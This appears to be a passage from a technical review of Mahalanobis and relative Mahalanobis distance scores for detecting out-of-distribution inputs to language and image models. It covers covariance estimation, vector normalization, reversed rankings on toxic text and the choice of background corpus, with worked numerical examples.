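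Lee and colleagues did not fit a single Gaussian to all the data. They computed one mean $\mu_c$ for each class $c$ and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, estimated from each example's deviation from its own class mean. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

$$s(x) = \min_{c}\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)$$

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by its link to the softmax. If each class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the log-odds between two classes are half the difference between their distances. The term $z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z$ appears in both distances and cancels, leaving a linear function of $z$. A softmax classifier's log-odds are also linear in its last hidden layer, so the two models are compatible. This doesn't prove that the hidden states are Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues say only that they might be.

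A summarizer or translator has no classes to compute means for. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, consider this a serious loss because fitting by class is important for good results on classifiers. Fitting by class may help because of a pattern that Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, found in image classifiers. An ID image tends to be close to one class mean and far from the others, whereas an OOD image's distances to the class means are more even. A single mean gives only one distance, so it can't show this difference.

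For text, the loss may be smaller. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of the distance on requests to a dialogue system. A single Gaussian over all the training data did about as well as one mean per class, and it lost less accuracy when there was less training data. Every version was far better than ordinary Euclidean distance, so most of the benefit came from accounting for variance and correlation. But the model was a classifier, and training it to separate classes may have arranged the hidden states in a way that training a text generator does not.

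### How many examples the covariance needs

In 1,000 dimensions, a covariance matrix has 500,500 distinct entries. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse, as *The Masked Sample Covariance Estimator* (2011) explains. With 800 training vectors, the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 200 directions, so the Mahalanobis formula would divide by zero.

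Having slightly more examples than dimensions makes the inverse exist, but it can still be very inaccurate. The table shows what standard results for Gaussian data predict in 1,000 dimensions when the true variance is 1 in every direction:

| Training examples | Range of estimated variances | Average score of new ID inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.03 to 3.30 | about 3,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.09 to 2.91 | about 2,000 |
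| 10,000 | 0.47 to 1.73 | about 1,110 |
| 100,000 | 0.81 to 1.21 | about 1,010 |

With 2,000 examples, some directions appear to have less than a tenth of their true variance, so deviations along them get more than ten times the weight they should. The training vectors still have an average score of 1,000, because the matrix fits their accidental patterns. New ID inputs average 2,000, so a threshold set from the training vectors would flag nearly every input.

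Ren and colleagues used 10,000 examples for the summarizer, whose hidden states have 1,024 dimensions, and 100,000 for the translation model, whose hidden states have 512. That is about 10 examples per dimension for the summarizer and almost 200 for the translation model. Judging by the table, the covariance estimate should be accurate for the translation model and noticeably noisy but usable for the summarizer.

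*How close is the sample covariance matrix to the actual covariance matrix?* (2010) proves more generally that a number of examples proportional to the number of dimensions is enough to estimate the covariance matrix to any chosen precision, apart from a factor that grows extremely slowly. *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) points out that fewer are enough if the vectors lie close to a subspace with fewer dimensions. These results don't guarantee an accurate MD, because they bound the error relative to the largest variance. An error that is tiny on that scale can still be large compared with the smallest variances, which affect MD most because it uses the inverse of the covariance matrix.

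The usual remedy is regularization, which in its simplest form adds a small constant $\gamma$ to every variance and uses $(\Sigma + \gamma I)^{-1}$ instead of $\Sigma^{-1}$. For example, if an input deviates by 0.05 along a direction with an estimated variance of 0.0001, that direction adds 25 to the score without regularization but only about 0.25 with $\gamma = 0.01$. A direction with a variance of 9 is practically unaffected.

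Another remedy is to drop the directions with the least variance. In *ReMaD*, Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) argue that a general model adapted to a narrow task leaves many directions almost unused, and that dividing by their tiny variances magnifies noise. They kept only enough directions to account for 95% or 99% of the total variance. On image models, this did better than both the full Mahalanobis distance and Euclidean distance in 22 of 24 comparisons.

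But low-variance directions can also help detect OOD inputs. Janiak and colleagues recomputed the score with only some of the directions, and for one of their image models, detection was best when the score relied mainly on the low-variance ones. A direction that is nearly constant in the training data is useful if OOD inputs differ from the training data along it, and harmful if it contains only estimation error. The operator can't tell which is true from the training data alone, because it depends on OOD inputs they haven't seen.

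### Several clusters, one mean

Even with unlimited data, a single Gaussian can be the wrong shape for the training vectors. Its only peak is at the mean, so a vector there gets the most normal score. If the training vectors form separate clusters, the mean can lie in an empty region between them.

If one-dimensional training data form two equally large clusters, centred at −5 and 5 and each with a variance of 1, the overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 26. An input at 0 scores zero, the lowest possible value, although there is hardly any training data there. A training input at the centre of a cluster scores 25/26, or about 0.96. If the operator fits a separate mean to each cluster instead, the input at 0 scores 25 and the one at the cluster's centre scores zero.

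Darrin and colleagues found clusters of this kind in translation models when they projected the encoder's hidden states onto two dimensions and plotted them with the fitted mean. They conclude that the assumption of a single peak is wrong for text generation. The plots cover only a couple of cases and don't measure how much the wrong shape harms detection. In the same paper, MD reached an average AUROC of 0.92 when the input was in a different language from the training data, and 0.78 when it was in the same language but from a different domain. These results would be surprising if OOD inputs usually fell in the gaps between clusters. Hidden states have hundreds of dimensions, so an OOD input can fall between two clusters along one direction and still get a high score because it is unusual in others.

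An operator could use a clustering algorithm to divide the training vectors into groups and treat these as the classes in Lee and colleagues' method. This requires choosing the number of groups, and it leaves less data for estimating each covariance matrix unless the groups share one. With 20 groups of 500 examples in 1,000 dimensions, no group has enough data for its own matrix, but together they supply 10,000 deviations for a shared one. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) gives this argument for sharing a matrix, and a second one. If each group has its own covariance matrix, the term $\log|\Sigma|$ in the log-density differs between groups. Comparing distances alone would then favour groups with a wide spread, so the operator has to compare full log-densities.

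### The length of the vector

Hidden-state vectors also vary in length, or distance from the origin, $\|z\| = \sqrt{z_1^2 + \dots + z_d^2}$. When the mean is close to the origin, doubling a vector's length roughly quadruples its score. If length has little to do with whether an input is familiar, it distorts the ranking.

Müller and Hein studied this in image classifiers. Gaussian vectors in about 1,000 dimensions should all have nearly the same length. In the SwinV2 model, the vectors' lengths varied far more, both within and between classes, and the longest vectors generally got the highest scores, whether the images were ID or OOD. Many OOD images had short vectors and were mistaken for ID. This can happen even with a plain black image, because it activates the network only weakly.

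Their solution, Mahalanobis++, is to divide every vector by its length before estimating the means and covariance, and to do the same to each new vector:

$$\hat{z} = \frac{z}{\|z\|}$$

Only the direction of the vector then matters. In tests on 44 image models with five OOD datasets, the average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and 41 of the models improved. For SwinV2 it fell from 41.6% to 26.7%. Two of the three models that got worse had vectors whose lengths were already about as uniform as the Gaussian model predicts, so the method had little to correct.

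Dividing a vector by its full length may scale it too much or too little, so Janiak and colleagues divide by $\|z\|^{\beta}$ instead, where $\beta = 0$ leaves the vector unchanged and $\beta = 1$ gives Mahalanobis++. With $\beta = 0.5$, a vector of length 100 is scaled to length 10. The best value of $\beta$ depended heavily on the model and the data, but they could usually choose a good one from measurements on ID data alone. They also found that the same distance could work well on one pretrained model and badly on another, and that a model's classification accuracy poorly predicted how well the distance would work on it.

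All of these tests used images. The norms of hidden states in language models may well vary too, but averaging over tokens changes them, and we can't assume that normalization would give the same gain on text.

### When the distance ranks inputs backwards

Clusters and uneven lengths make the Gaussian fit the ID data poorly. The score can also fail because of how the OOD data are arranged, as Saghir (2026) found on text in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*. Saghir mainly used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, without fine-tuning it. Each of the four tasks had an ordinary class as ID and an unwanted class as OOD. The unwanted classes were toxic messages to a chatbot, jailbreak prompts (which try to get a model to break its rules), hateful tweets and spam text messages. For each task, Saghir used 200 to 250 ID examples as reference data.

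Saghir applied the distance to nine numbers summarizing each input's "trajectory", the way its hidden states changed from layer to layer, rather than to the hidden states themselves. Some of the numbers measured how much a token's vector changed direction between neighbouring layers, and others measured how the variation between tokens grew or shrank. The score was their Mahalanobis distance from the ID reference, with a small regularization constant. There were more than 20 reference examples per dimension, so the results are unlikely to be due to having too little data to estimate the covariance.

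The length of the text was an obvious confounder, since the jailbreak prompts were on average more than three times as long as the ordinary ones and the spam messages more than twice as long as the others. A score that simply measured length would appear to detect both. Saghir therefore sorted the inputs into bins by number of tokens and drew equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs from each bin. The table gives AUROCs before and after this matching for the Mahalanobis distance and for another score, Input-D²H, which combines how widely the token vectors spread with how far they drift between layers:

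| OOD class | Input-D²H, all inputs | Input-D²H, matched | Distance, all inputs | Distance, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.828 | 0.848 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 0.836 | 0.455 | 0.765 | 0.850 |
| Toxic messages | 0.678 | 0.504 | 0.419 | 0.420 |
| Hateful tweets | 0.551 | 0.514 | 0.379 | 0.395 |

Matching the two classes by length reduced Input-D²H's performance on spam from seemingly excellent to barely better than chance. Matching discarded 70% of the spam-task inputs, so the lower result applies only to lengths that both classes share. The Mahalanobis distance still separated the classes on spam and jailbreak prompts after matching. On toxic messages and hateful tweets, it did worse than chance (below 0.5) both before and after matching, so the unwanted inputs tended to score as more normal than the ordinary ones.

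An AUROC below 0.5 might mean that the nine numbers contained no useful information and the ranking was partly luck. Saghir checked this by training a linear classifier on the same nine numbers, using labelled examples of toxic messages and hateful tweets. On new, length-matched tweets, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.644, compared with 0.444 for the distance. On new toxic messages, the classifier reached 0.656 and the distance 0.457. The nine numbers therefore did contain useful information, but the distance was a poor way to extract it. For the tweets, the 95% confidence interval of the distance score ran from 0.405 to 0.492, entirely below chance. For the toxic messages it ran from 0.374 to 0.540, which includes 0.5, so that reversal is less certain.

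### How a farther group can score as more normal

The centre of the hateful tweets lay farther from the reference mean than the centre of the ordinary ones, and the same was true of the OOD class in all four tasks. A short derivation shows how a class can have a lower average score even when its centre is farther away.

Let $Z$ be a random member of some group of inputs, $\nu$ the group's own mean and $C$ its covariance. The reference mean is $\mu$, and $P$ stands for the inverse covariance matrix of the reference data. The deviation from the reference splits into two parts:

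$$Z - \mu = (Z - \nu) + (\nu - \mu)$$

Putting this into the distance formula and multiplying out gives

$$(Z-\mu)^{\top}P(Z-\mu) = (Z-\nu)^{\top}P(Z-\nu) + 2(\nu-\mu)^{\top}P(Z-\nu) + (\nu-\mu)^{\top}P(\nu-\mu)$$

Now average over the group. The middle term vanishes, because the average of $Z - \nu$ is zero. The average of $(Z-\nu)^{\top}P(Z-\nu)$ is $\operatorname{tr}(PC)$, where the trace $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result is

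$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{MD}(Z)\big] = \underbrace{(\nu-\mu)^{\top}P(\nu-\mu)}_{\text{displacement of the centre}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{tr}(PC)}_{\text{spread}}$$

The argument does not assume that either group is Gaussian. An OOD group whose centre is farther away has a lower average score whenever its smaller spread lowers the average by more than the displacement raises it.

A one-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose ID inputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and OOD inputs have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. The average score is 0 + 1 = 1 for ID inputs and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for OOD inputs. If both groups are Gaussian, the distance has an AUROC of 0.41. Using the raw value as the OOD score would give 0.67, because OOD inputs tend to have higher values. The distance ignores which side of the ID mean an input lies on, and the extreme values on both sides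 are mostly ID. A linear classifier can learn from labels which side OOD inputs tend to lie on, which would explain how Saghir's classifier succeeded with the same nine numbers.

These are the differences between the OOD and ID averages on Saghir's held-out, length-matched inputs:

| OOD class | Displacement | Spread | Total | AUROC of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic messages | +0.7 | −2.4 | −1.7 | 0.457 |
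| Hateful tweets | +0.4 | −2.1 | −1.7 | 0.444 |
| Jailbreak prompts | +4.1 | −1.1 | +3.0 | 0.657 |
| Spam | +5.1 | +4.3 | +9.4 | 0.742 |

For scale, inputs distributed exactly like the reference data would average 9, the number of features. The jailbreak prompts were also less spread out than ordinary prompts, but their centre was so far away that the distance still ranked them mostly in the right order. Only 18 jailbreak prompts remained after matching, so their AUROC is very uncertain.

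The identity concerns averages, whereas AUROC compares individual inputs, so a lower average does not guarantee an AUROC below 0.5. To test how spread affects the ranking, Saghir moved each OOD point in feature space directly towards or away from its group's centre until the OOD and ID spreads were equal, keeping the centres fixed. The AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 on hateful tweets and from 0.457 to 0.572 on toxic messages. On spam it fell from 0.742 to 0.636, because the wide spread of the spam messages had been raising it. This is good evidence that spread affects the ranking, though the moved points may not correspond to any possible text. An operator couldn't use this adjustment as a correction, because it requires knowing which inputs are OOD.

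Saghir did not establish why the toxic and hateful texts were more tightly grouped. One plausible reason is that abusive messages resemble one another, while ordinary conversation covers all subjects and styles. If so, the problem could arise wherever the unwanted inputs are a narrow category and the training data are varied.

### How common the reversal is

Two further tests gave the same pattern. With toxic comments from news sites as the OOD data, the AUROC was 0.467, and with ironic tweets it was 0.435. Both confidence intervals lay entirely below 0.5. Saghir had fixed the features, the direction of the score and the test procedure before computing the results, so neither reversal came from choosing a favourable set-up afterwards.

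Ten other evaluations showed no clear reversal. The distance did better than chance in five of them, including those on news topics, encyclopedia topics and prompt injections (instructions hidden in a model's input). The other five were inconclusive. The AUROC was 0.792 when the OOD inputs were encyclopedia entries on different topics. The reversals were all on toxicity, hate or irony, where the OOD texts come from the same kind of source as the ID texts but differ in tone. A change of topic seems more likely than a change of tone to move the centre far enough to outweigh any difference in spread.

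The models were also small, with 360 million to 4 billion parameters. Across five of them, the AUROC for each of the four original tasks almost always stayed on the same side of 0.5, so the result doesn't depend on one model. But larger or fine-tuned models may represent toxicity or irony differently.

The nine trajectory features are another reason for caution, because the usual detector works on the hidden states themselves. Saghir included one comparison that used averaged final-layer hidden states and scored each input by its cosine distance to the ten nearest reference examples, without a covariance matrix. On toxic messages its AUROC was 0.302, an even more backward ranking than with the trajectory features. On spam it reached 0.891, better than the trajectory distance. The reversal on toxic messages is therefore not peculiar to the nine features, although Saghir did not report a plain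 Mahalanobis distance on the same hidden states.

Reversing the score would improve the ranking on hateful tweets, but only to 0.556, well below the linear classifier's 0.644. On spam, reversing it would lower the result from 0.742 to 0.258. Choosing the right direction for each task requires labelled OOD examples, and an operator who has those could train a classifier instead.

Saghir also tried remedies that need only ID data. Flagging inputs whose distance was unusually large or small compared with ID inputs raised the AUROC on the news-site comments from 0.468 to 0.502, which is still chance, and lowered it on spam from 0.831 to 0.691. Scaling the feature vectors to unit length, much as in Mahalanobis++, raised the news-site figure from 0.467 to 0.521, but the confidence interval still included 0.5. Regularization made almost no difference to the reversals but mattered more for jailbreak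 prompts, where the held-out AUROC fell from 0.66 with a constant of 0.0001 to 0.48 with a constant of 1.

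## Relative Mahalanobis distance: subtracting a background corpus

The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) is an input's Mahalanobis distance (MD) from the training data minus its MD from a background corpus, a second body of text that represents inputs in general. RMD subtracts the background distance because much of a text's MD comes from directions in which nearly all text varies. Two BBC articles might differ in length, formality and how much they quote, and each difference can add to the distance without making either article less typical of the BBC. A change of domain may show up in only a few of a thousand directions, so the distance contributed by the others can easily obscure it.

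### How a clear shift gets lost in the total

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem on simulated data. Each vector had 1,024 numbers, and the two ID classes differed only in the first, which averaged −1 in one class and 1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.25. In the OOD data, the first number averaged −3 or 3. The other 1,023 numbers followed the same distribution in all the data.

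The first number alone separates ID from OOD perfectly, because the average OOD value is eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean. That distance adds 8² = 64 to the MD. But the other 1,023 numbers add about 1,023, and their total varies between inputs with a standard deviation of about 45, so a gap of 64 is not large compared with the noise. A normal approximation predicts an AUROC of 0.83 for the MD, and the researchers measured 0.831.

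A similar pattern appeared in a real image classifier. The ID images came from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and the OOD images from CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs in ten other classes. Along the 120 directions with the most variance, the OOD images were clearly farther from the class means than the ID images. Along the remaining directions, which contributed a large part of the total distance, the two groups were about equally far from the means. The AUROC was 0.75.

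One response is to keep only the directions with the most variance. Keeping 76 worked best, with an AUROC of 0.797, but choosing that number required labelled OOD images. Keeping the high-variance directions is also not a safe general rule, since Janiak and colleagues found an image model for which the low-variance directions were the useful ones.

### The original formula, for classifiers

The 2021 method keeps every direction and subtracts a second distance:

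$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \min_k \big[\mathrm{MD}_k(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z)\big]$$

Here $\mathrm{MD}_k$ is the distance to the mean of class $k$, using one covariance matrix shared by all classes. $\mathrm{MD}_0$ is the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to the same training data without the class labels, so the method needs no outside data.

In the simulation, the class Gaussians and the pooled Gaussian are almost identical in the 1,023 uninformative numbers, so their contributions, including the noise, cancel. They differ in the first number because pooling the two classes gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.06 instead of 0.06. An average ID input scores about 0 and an average OOD input about 56. The gap is slightly smaller than before, but hardly any noise remains, and the AUROC is 1.

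The table gives AUROCs on four near shifts, before and after fine-tuning on the ID data. CLINC is a set of user requests sorted by intent, with unsupported intents as OOD. The DNA task has ten classes of bacteria as ID and 60 others as OOD. The text and DNA models are versions of BERT, and the image model is a Vision Transformer.

| ID and OOD data | MD, pretrained | RMD, pretrained | MD, fine-tuned | RMD, fine-tuned |
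|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC, unsupported intents | 0.755 | 0.920 | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| Bacterial DNA, other bacteria | 0.485 | 0.604 | 0.559 | 0.720 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.672 | 0.799 | 0.944 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.849 | 0.897 | 0.999 | 0.988 |

RMD was better in all four cases before fine-tuning, but afterwards it was better only on DNA. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning on labelled data had already removed most of the uninformative directions. They also tested an image model called BiT, but its CIFAR-100 figures are identical before and after fine-tuning, which looks like a copying error.

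On DNA, the plain distance's performance also depended on when training stopped. With a smaller network trained from scratch, the plain distance's AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.53 as the classifier's accuracy on new ID data rose from 82% to 86%. RMD improved with accuracy and then levelled off. With BERT, the plain distance reached 0.775 early in fine-tuning, above RMD's final 0.720. But an operator without OOD data could not have known to stop there, and the classifier was less accurate at that point.

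Plain MD has remained weak on near shifts in later image work. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports this weakness and describes RMD as a version of the distance tailored to near shifts.

### From class labels to an outside corpus

This version does not carry over directly to a summarizer or translator. Without classes, the training Gaussian and the pooled Gaussian are the same, so every input would score zero. In their 2022 paper, Ren and colleagues took the background from outside the training data instead. For the BBC summarizer they used C4, a very large collection of English web pages. With $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ as the background's mean and covariance, the score of an input is

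$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = (z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) - (z-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

The output has a score of the same form, so the full method fits four Gaussians:

| Gaussian | Texts | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | 10,000 BBC articles | encoder |
| Background inputs | 10,000 C4 pages | encoder |
| Training outputs | the human-written summaries of the BBC articles | decoder |
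| Background outputs | the model's own summaries of the C4 pages | decoder |

All the hidden states come from the same fine-tuned model, including those for C4. Scoring a new article then takes four steps:

1. Run the article through the encoder and average the last-layer hidden states to get $z$.
2. Subtract the distance to the background inputs from the distance to the training inputs. This is the input RMD, and a system can already abstain on it.
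3. Otherwise, let the model write its summary and average the decoder's hidden states.
4. Subtract the distance to the background outputs from the distance to the training outputs. This is the output RMD.

The output background uses the model's own summaries because web pages do not come with human-written ones. Another reason is that generated summaries may contain the faults that the model produces on unfamiliar text, which increases the contrast with the human-written summaries.

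In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) asked MetaMath, a model fine-tuned on mathematics problems, whether there are nuclear power plants in the US. It divided 30 states by 50 to get 60%, then took 60% of 50 and gave 30 as its answer. A background corpus of the model's own outputs would include faulty text like this.

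As a side effect, the two output Gaussians differ in authorship as well as domain. People wrote the training outputs, while the model wrote the background outputs and writes every output the system will score. Even a summary of an ordinary BBC article may therefore look a little like the background. This can shift all the scores upwards, but it matters less for ranking because it affects ID and OOD outputs alike.

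### A worked example

Suppose the hidden states have two dimensions, and both the training data and the background have a mean of (0, 0). The training data has variances of 9 and 1 in the two dimensions, and the background has variances of 9 and 9. So texts in general vary as much as the training texts in the first dimension and much more in the second.

| Input | MD to training data | MD to background | RMD |
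|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 0) | 81/9 + 0 = 9 | 81/9 + 0 = 9 | 0 |
| (0, 3) | 0 + 9/1 = 9 | 0 + 9/9 = 1 | 8 |
| (30, 0) | 900/9 + 0 = 100 | 900/9 + 0 = 100 | 0 |

MD gives (9, 0) and (0, 3) the same score, since both are three training standard deviations from the mean. RMD gives them scores of 0 and 8. The point (9, 0) deviates in a direction in which all text varies, so subtracting the background distance cancels its score. A deviation like that of (0, 3) is rare in the training data but ordinary in the background, so most of its score remains after the subtraction.

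RMD can miss an input that is far from both corpora. The input (30, 0) is ten standard deviations from the mean of both, yet it gets the same RMD as an input exactly at the mean, because subtraction removes a real shift along a shared direction as thoroughly as it removes harmless variation. Plain MD would easily flag this input.

When the two Gaussians have the same mean and their variances lie along the same perpendicular directions, the general form is

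$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} a_i\left(\frac{1}{\lambda_i} - \frac{1}{\lambda_{0,i}}\right)$$

where $a_i$ is the squared deviation along direction $i$, $\lambda_i$ is the training variance and $\lambda_{0,i}$ is the background variance. Equal variances give a direction a weight of zero. If the background varies less than the training data, the weight is negative, and moving away from the training mean makes an input look more normal. With a training variance of 9 and a background variance of 4, for instance, a deviation of 9 contributes 9 − 20.25 = −11.25.

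### A likelihood ratio without its constant

RMD adapts an earlier method that compares probabilities. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a model to predict bacterial DNA one letter at a time. The probability it gave a sequence depended heavily on the proportion of G and C, so a sequence from an unknown bacterium could get a high probability merely because of its composition. Using this probability to detect unknown bacteria gave an AUROC of 0.626.

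To correct for this, they trained a second model on the same DNA with typically 10% to 20% of the letters changed at random. The changes disrupted each bacterium's distinctive patterns but left the general statistics largely intact. They then divided the first model's probability by the second's. If both models capture the general statistics equally well, that part cancels. They suggest that in text, very common words would be the equivalent of the general statistics.

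Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that the ratio is the right score in principle. If the density of OOD inputs were known, no other score would catch more of them at a given false-alarm rate (the Neyman–Pearson lemma). Any background is a stand-in for that unknown density. On this view, ranking by plain density, as MD does, amounts to using a background with the same density everywhere.

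For two Gaussians, the log-density formula gives

$$\log\frac{p_0(z)}{p(z)} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{RMD}(z) - \log\frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma|}\right)$$

where $p$ is the training density, $p_0$ is the background density, and the determinant $|\Sigma|$ is the product of the variances along the perpendicular directions. RMD leaves out the last term. Because that term is the same for every input, leaving it out does not affect the ranking or the AUROC, but it changes which score corresponds to equal density.

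In their 2022 paper, Ren and colleagues suggest reading a negative score as relatively in-domain and a positive one as OOD. This puts the boundary at zero, where the two densities are equal only if the determinants are equal. In the worked example the determinants are 9 and 81, so the densities are equal at RMD = ln 9, or about 2.2. No input in that example can have a negative score. The input (0, 1), for instance, scores 0.89, even though its training density is almost twice its background density.

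The gap grows with the number of dimensions. Take 1,000 dimensions, a shared mean, and a background variance twice the training variance in each:

| | RMD |
|---|---|
| Typical training input | 500, give or take 22 |
| Equal density | 1,000 × ln 2 ≈ 693 |
| Typical background input | 1,000, give or take 45 |

The two groups hardly overlap, so RMD separates them almost perfectly, but a threshold of zero would flag every input from both.

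Adding the constant back would not give a reliable threshold either. The calculation is valid only if both sets of vectors are Gaussian, and Müller and Hein found that image features often are not. Small errors also add up, since overestimating the variance ratio by 1% in each of 1,000 dimensions moves the equal-density point by 10. Equal density is also the best cut-off only if both kinds of input are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally serious.

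Some software takes the square root of each distance before subtracting. The result is no longer a likelihood ratio, and it can rank inputs differently. For example, an input with squared distances of 900 and 800 has an RMD of 100, so it ranks as more out-of-distribution than an input with squared distances of 400 and 310, whose RMD is 90. With square roots, the differences are 1.7 and 2.4, so the order reverses.

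*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) used the square-root version, with C4 as the background, to detect unsupported statements. Of the 46 uncertainty scores tested, MD and RMD were each among the five weakest in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. This is weak evidence about OOD detection, because the test questions came from the same datasets as the data used to fit the distances, so there was little unfamiliar input to detect. An invented fact also need not have unusual hidden states.

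### The link to logistic regression

If both corpora have the same covariance matrix, with inverse $P$, the term $z^{\top}Pz$ cancels, as it did for two classes with a shared covariance:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = 2(\mu_0-\mu)^{\top}P\,z + \mu^{\top}P\mu - \mu_0^{\top}P\mu_0$$

This is a linear function of $z$, a weighted sum of the hidden-state dimensions plus a constant. The determinants are now also equal, so a value of zero means the two densities are equal.

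A linear score can correct a backward ranking of the kind Saghir found. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the ID inputs had a mean of 0, the more tightly grouped OOD inputs had a mean of 0.5, and MD had an AUROC of 0.41. A background with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 gives

$$\mathrm{RMD}(x) = x^2 - (x-1)^2 = 2x - 1$$

which raises the AUROC to 0.67. But a background with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4 gives $\tfrac{3}{4}x^2$, which ranks inputs exactly as MD does. Subtracting a background therefore fixes the reversal only if the background's mean lies on the same side as the OOD inputs.

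Logistic regression finds a linear score of this kind directly. The operator labels the training vectors 0 and the background vectors 1, and the algorithm fits the weights that best predict the labels. Ren and colleagues used the resulting log-odds as another OOD score.

With 1,024 dimensions, logistic regression estimates 1,025 numbers, while RMD's two covariance matrices together have more than a million distinct entries. Logistic regression also doesn't assume that the vectors are Gaussian, but it only uses differences that a weighted sum can express. In the worked example, the two corpora have the same mean and differ only in spread, so a linear classifier would distinguish them no better than chance, whereas RMD uses the difference in spread. In the 2022 experiments, the classifier was better at detecting articles from other news publishers, but RMD was better at ranking near shifts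 between ID data and far shifts.

Both methods learn a contrast between two particular corpora. If web pages contain leftover navigation menus and BBC articles do not, either score may depend on menus, which would not help detect that a chat dialogue is out of distribution.

### Choosing a background

Ren and colleagues recommend making the background as general as possible. Zhang and colleagues argue that it should cover human language as a whole rather than treat all strings of characters as equally likely, because almost all strings are gibberish, while real OOD inputs are nearly always meaningful language. A narrow background also risks negative weights, since it may vary less than the training data in some directions.

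They use the pretrained model as the background. They divide the probability it assigns to a text by the probability the fine-tuned model assigns, which requires no background corpus or covariance matrix. With newsgroup posts as ID data and sentences from movie reviews as OOD, the fine-tuned model's probability alone had an AUROC of 0.008 for the smaller Llama 2 model, so it ranked the texts almost perfectly backwards. The ratio had an AUROC of 1.000. The ranking was probably reversed because newsgroup posts are much longer than single sentences and so have lower total probabilities. Length affects both models' probabilities similarly, so the ratio removes most of its effect.

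The background text should also come in the same units as the inputs. Ren and colleagues' summarizer reads whole documents, so they used whole web pages as its background. Their translation model reads single sentences, so they used ParaCrawl, a large collection of sentence pairs from the web. Sentences cut from C4 gave similar results.

With mean pooling, the length of the background texts matters. If the hidden states of different tokens varied independently, an average over 500 tokens would have a twentieth of the variance of an average over 25. Using long documents as the background for a sentence translator could then make the background variances much smaller than the training variances. The weights would turn negative, and the most unusual sentences could get the lowest scores. Real tokens are not independent, so the effect would be weaker but in the same direction.

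The background and the training data will inevitably overlap, since any broad sample of the web includes news. A moderate amount of overlap does little harm. If half of the background in the worked example were texts like the training data, the background's second variance would fall from 9 to 5, and the score of (0, 3) would fall from 8 to 7.2. With 90% overlap the score would be 4, and with complete overlap it would be zero for every input.

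RMD also fails when OOD inputs resemble the training data more than the background does. It then scores them as in-distribution, as happened with the legal texts in the translation experiments. A background closer to the task might provide a finer contrast, and the TrustSQL benchmark uses database questions from the TriageSQL dataset for this role. But a narrower background covers fewer of the inputs the model might receive.

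A suitable background corpus may not exist. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of translating from a less widely spoken language, for which a large and varied corpus is hard to find. Valdenegro-Toro makes a similar point about likelihood ratios in general, which require identifying the background statistics and then training a model of them.

Even a good background corpus does not guarantee better detection. *Resultant* (2024) points out that subtracting a background widens the average gap between ID and OOD scores only if the background model assigns higher likelihood to the OOD inputs. For RMD, OOD inputs must therefore be closer to the background than ID inputs. This condition is useful but incomplete because it leaves out noise. In the 1,024-dimensional simulation, the OOD inputs were farther from the background, so subtraction shrank the average gap from 64 to about 56, but the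 AUROC still rose from 0.83 to 1.

Mean pooling discards information that no background corpus can recover. Hofmann and colleagues constructed two-token ID texts with one token near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1), and two-token OOD texts with one token near (−1, 1) and the other near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no score computed from the average, including RMD, can distinguish them.

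### Inputs unlike either corpus

An English news summarizer with a background corpus of English web text might receive inputs far from both corpora, such as computer code, a page in Finnish or a corrupted file. Agnimo and colleagues state that such inputs get a small RMD, while an input far from the training data but close to the background gets a large one. In 2021, Ren and colleagues similarly explained their simulation by saying that the difference is nearly zero for OOD inputs because neither Gaussian fits them. However, their plot shows positive scores for OOD inputs and scores near zero for ID inputs.

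An input far from both corpora can have a low or high RMD, depending on its direction from the mean. In the worked example, (30, 0) and (0, 30) are both ten background standard deviations from the mean, but the RMD of (30, 0) is 0 and that of (0, 30) is 900 − 100 = 800. Squared distances grow quickly, so the difference between two large ones can be very large.

The score can even be strongly negative. In one dimension, let the training data have a mean of 0 and the background a mean of 3, both with a variance of 1. Then

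$$\mathrm{RMD}(x) = x^2 - (x-3)^2 = 6x - 9$$

An average training input scores −9. An input at −10, ten standard deviations away on the side opposite the background, scores −69, so it appears far more typical of the training data than actual training inputs do. Logistic regression has the same weakness, since its score also keeps falling in that direction.

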